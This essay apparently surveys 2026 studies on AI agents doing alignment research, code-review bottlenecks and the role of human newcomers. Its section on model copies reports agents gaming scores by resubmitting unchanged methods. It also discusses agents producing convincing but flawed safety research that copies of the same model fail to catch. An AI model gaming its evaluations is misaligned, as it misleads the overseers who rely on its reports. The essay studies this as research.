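A company with enough computing power can start a hundred AI agents in an afternoon, while a fellowship takes months to produce one more researcher. An agent is an AI system that works through a long task by itself, for example by writing code, running it and reacting to the results. If agents can do safety research, the field can add research labour without recruiting anyone, and the scarce human skills will be the ones agents lack. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, built research agents because they had far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Their agents outperformed human researchers on one problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

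### Problems that come with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults of language models to fix. The agents tried to make small models less likely to deceive people, flatter them, make up facts, reveal private information, show social bias, seek power, hide uncertainty, exploit loopholes in a task, give in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) or obey instructions hidden in data.

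Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent chose a method, described it in a short paper, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw the score and tried again. The agents could read one another's results.

Each fault had three to five tests. Chen and colleagues scored a method on each test by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, so going from 40% to 70% closes half the gap. They combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. They also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test the agents never saw.

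For seven of the faults, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience proposed 30 methods, spending up to eight hours on each. Chen and colleagues implemented these ideas and scored them the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on every fault, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

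Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents learned from every attempt while the researchers never saw a score. They add that the agents' result is inflated because it is the best of about 150 attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error were typically 3 points, the best would appear about 8 points better than the rest. Picking the best attempt couldn't by itself explain the result on deception, but the chance to learn from feedback might explain much of it.

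Chen and colleagues also made a comparison that is more useful for field-building, between 30 searches that started from a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Starting from an experienced researcher's idea made no measurable difference, and starting from a newcomer's presumably wouldn't either. This doesn't show that human ideas are worthless, because all the agents had read the same published research, and those given a human idea could drop it after a fair try.

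People still chose the faults and the tests. The choice of tests mattered because when agents worked towards a single test, their improvements didn't carry over to others. Someone who builds varied tests for a fault that nobody can yet measure would therefore give agents a new problem to work on. Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which is what the evidence supports.

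The agents were also cheap. Five agents at about $4 an hour each cost $960 for 48 hours, not counting the computers that trained the models, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. In a separate early test, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and raised that version's alignment score to 65% within about 60 hours. The released model scored 72%. Faults that appear only after days of work would take much longer to study, because adding agents doesn't make a week-long experiment finish sooner.

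### Questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data unlike the data it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two original papers graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, and gave scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

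The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for things like a bug in the software that ran the agents. Before the study, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents failed because of poor judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both tested good ideas on small datasets and gave up on them too early. Neither fundamentally changed direction after the first ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

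Chen and Kirgis used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so its general ability can't explain why agents succeeded in one study and failed in the other. Most likely, the successful agents did better because they could use a score to see when an idea was working. But Chen's agents also worked in teams with purpose-built software, and Kirgis's had to meet the standard of a leading conference.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5. The main gap for field-building is that no human newcomer tried to answer the same questions in six days, while the original authors had worked on them for months. Many first-year fellows would probably fail too, so the study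 doesn't show that recruits have the judgement agents lack.

### More code than people can check

Software companies adopted agents early, so they offer evidence about what happens when one step of a project speeds up. In June 2025, one company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within a year, measured in pull requests (sets of code changes that a developer submits for others to review). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. By April 2026, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2.

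AI probably caused only part of this increase, and it is unclear how much. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is an increase of 46%. But the developers chose when to start, so the estimate would be too high if some started just as they became busier. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, give about 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

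The company's number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half, so there were twice as many per reviewer. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the reviewing. The share of changes that developers had to undo didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. This is less reassuring for safety research, because a wrong result about a model's behaviour may not cause a visible failure that prompts anyone to withdraw it.

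Human review also seems to be less common where people rely heavily on AI to build AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for it. Among "fleet operators", which seems to mean people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. This group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, so agents can't be the whole explanation.

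In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers to compare those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who didn't. With autonomous agents, coding activity rose by 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. App marketplaces gained somewhat more new apps, but the researchers found no increase in total usage.

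This design can't rule out that people adopt agents when they are about to write more code anyway. The gap between 180% and 30% is harder to dismiss because both figures describe the same developers. However, some of the new projects may not have reached a release yet.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so one is a poor substitute for the other. If both carry equal weight, doubling AI effort raises output by 21%, and no amount of extra AI effort can raise it by more than 26%. After the doubling, adding 10% more human effort would raise output by 8.7%, compared with 4.5% before. If safety research works similarly, adding agents strengthens the case for recruiting people, but only those who can do the human part of the work.

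### Why copies of one model are less independent than people

In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the agents' methods for reducing flattery used the same basic training technique, as did 95% of those for reducing power seeking. This was partly because the agents were copies of one model, and partly because they shared a literature review and one another's results. The similarity didn't seem to limit their scores. On two other faults, they switched techniques when a different one worked better.

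The human ideas weren't more original on average. An AI judge gave them novelty scores of 36 for flattery and 41 for power seeking, compared with 39 and 42 for the agents' winning methods. People's advantage is that they differ from one another, because they have had different teachers and made different mistakes. Copies of a model share all their training, so an assumption that misleads one is likely to mislead the rest, and a hundred more copies may add little to a parallel search.

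Shared blind spots are especially harmful when copies check one another's work. Suppose a reviewer misses one error in ten. Three independent reviewers would all miss only one in 1,000. But if half of the errors that one copy misses are missed by all copies, three copies would together miss about one in 20, and so would three hundred.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' attempts. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Claude Opus 4.8, which also powered the agents, confirmed each case, so the true rate could be higher if the model misses some forms of cheating.

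*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar worry to alignment research as a whole. It argues that even if no AI attempts sabotage, agents could produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. People would then trust an AI system that isn't safe. Checking the work with a different company's model should help, but the similar failures of Claude and GPT in Kirgis's study suggest that models from different companies aren't fully independent either.

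### What agents leave for newcomers to do

One reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* guessed that half of the next year's newcomers will never catch up with AI systems in research ability, and expected this to hold back their careers. Mentors would gain nothing from working with these newcomers, so they would have few chances to improve. They could still manage agents, but the reader expected agents to soon take over that job too, at least from people without enough background in AI safety.

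No data supports the figure of one half, but Chen's results make the worry plausible for well-defined experiments. Employers already expect to need fewer junior staff for such work. Anyone who starts training now will also compete with next year's agents, which may no longer fail in the ways Kirgis and colleagues describe.

Others in the discussion replied that recruits use AI too, and that it can quickly fill gaps in their knowledge that once took years to close. AI might then make newcomers useful even sooner than the year or less that Bergal has often seen. Open-source software provides some support for this. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 67.5% of the pull requests people wrote with AI came from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing. Projects approved these outsiders' work faster than core members' work, whereas outsiders working without AI waited longer. But most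 of the pull requests written with AI received no explicit review, so faster approval doesn't show that the work was good.

Evidence from inside the company is less favourable to beginners. He and colleagues found that AI raised output by 27% among ordinary engineers and 42% among senior ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Even the ordinary engineers were professionals. They also cite research in which the people able to evaluate and debug AI's code were still mostly experienced developers, and access to AI widened the gap.

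Someone can be worse than an agent at research and still be useful. Suppose a research lead's agents produce 30 results a month, but the lead has time to check only 10. A newcomer who can reliably check three more would raise the number of checked results to 13, even if the agents are better at running experiments. Starting more agents would not raise that number.

The pessimistic view therefore seems right about recruits whose main skill is running experiments that someone else has designed. The optimistic view is more convincing about people who can choose a question, build a test for it or notice that a result is wrong. Few newcomers can do this when they arrive, and many researchers learned it by running the kinds of experiment that agents now run. Programmes may have to teach it more directly, for example by giving fellows a mix of sound and faulty agent results and seeing which faults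 they find.

None of these studies tested beginners in safety research. A fellowship could test them by giving every research lead the same agents and randomly assigning new fellows to half of the leads. After six months, experts who didn't know which leads had fellows would grade the results. The fellowship would also need to record how many hours each lead spent supervising, because a fellow who improves the results only by taking up more of the lead's time may not have added anything.
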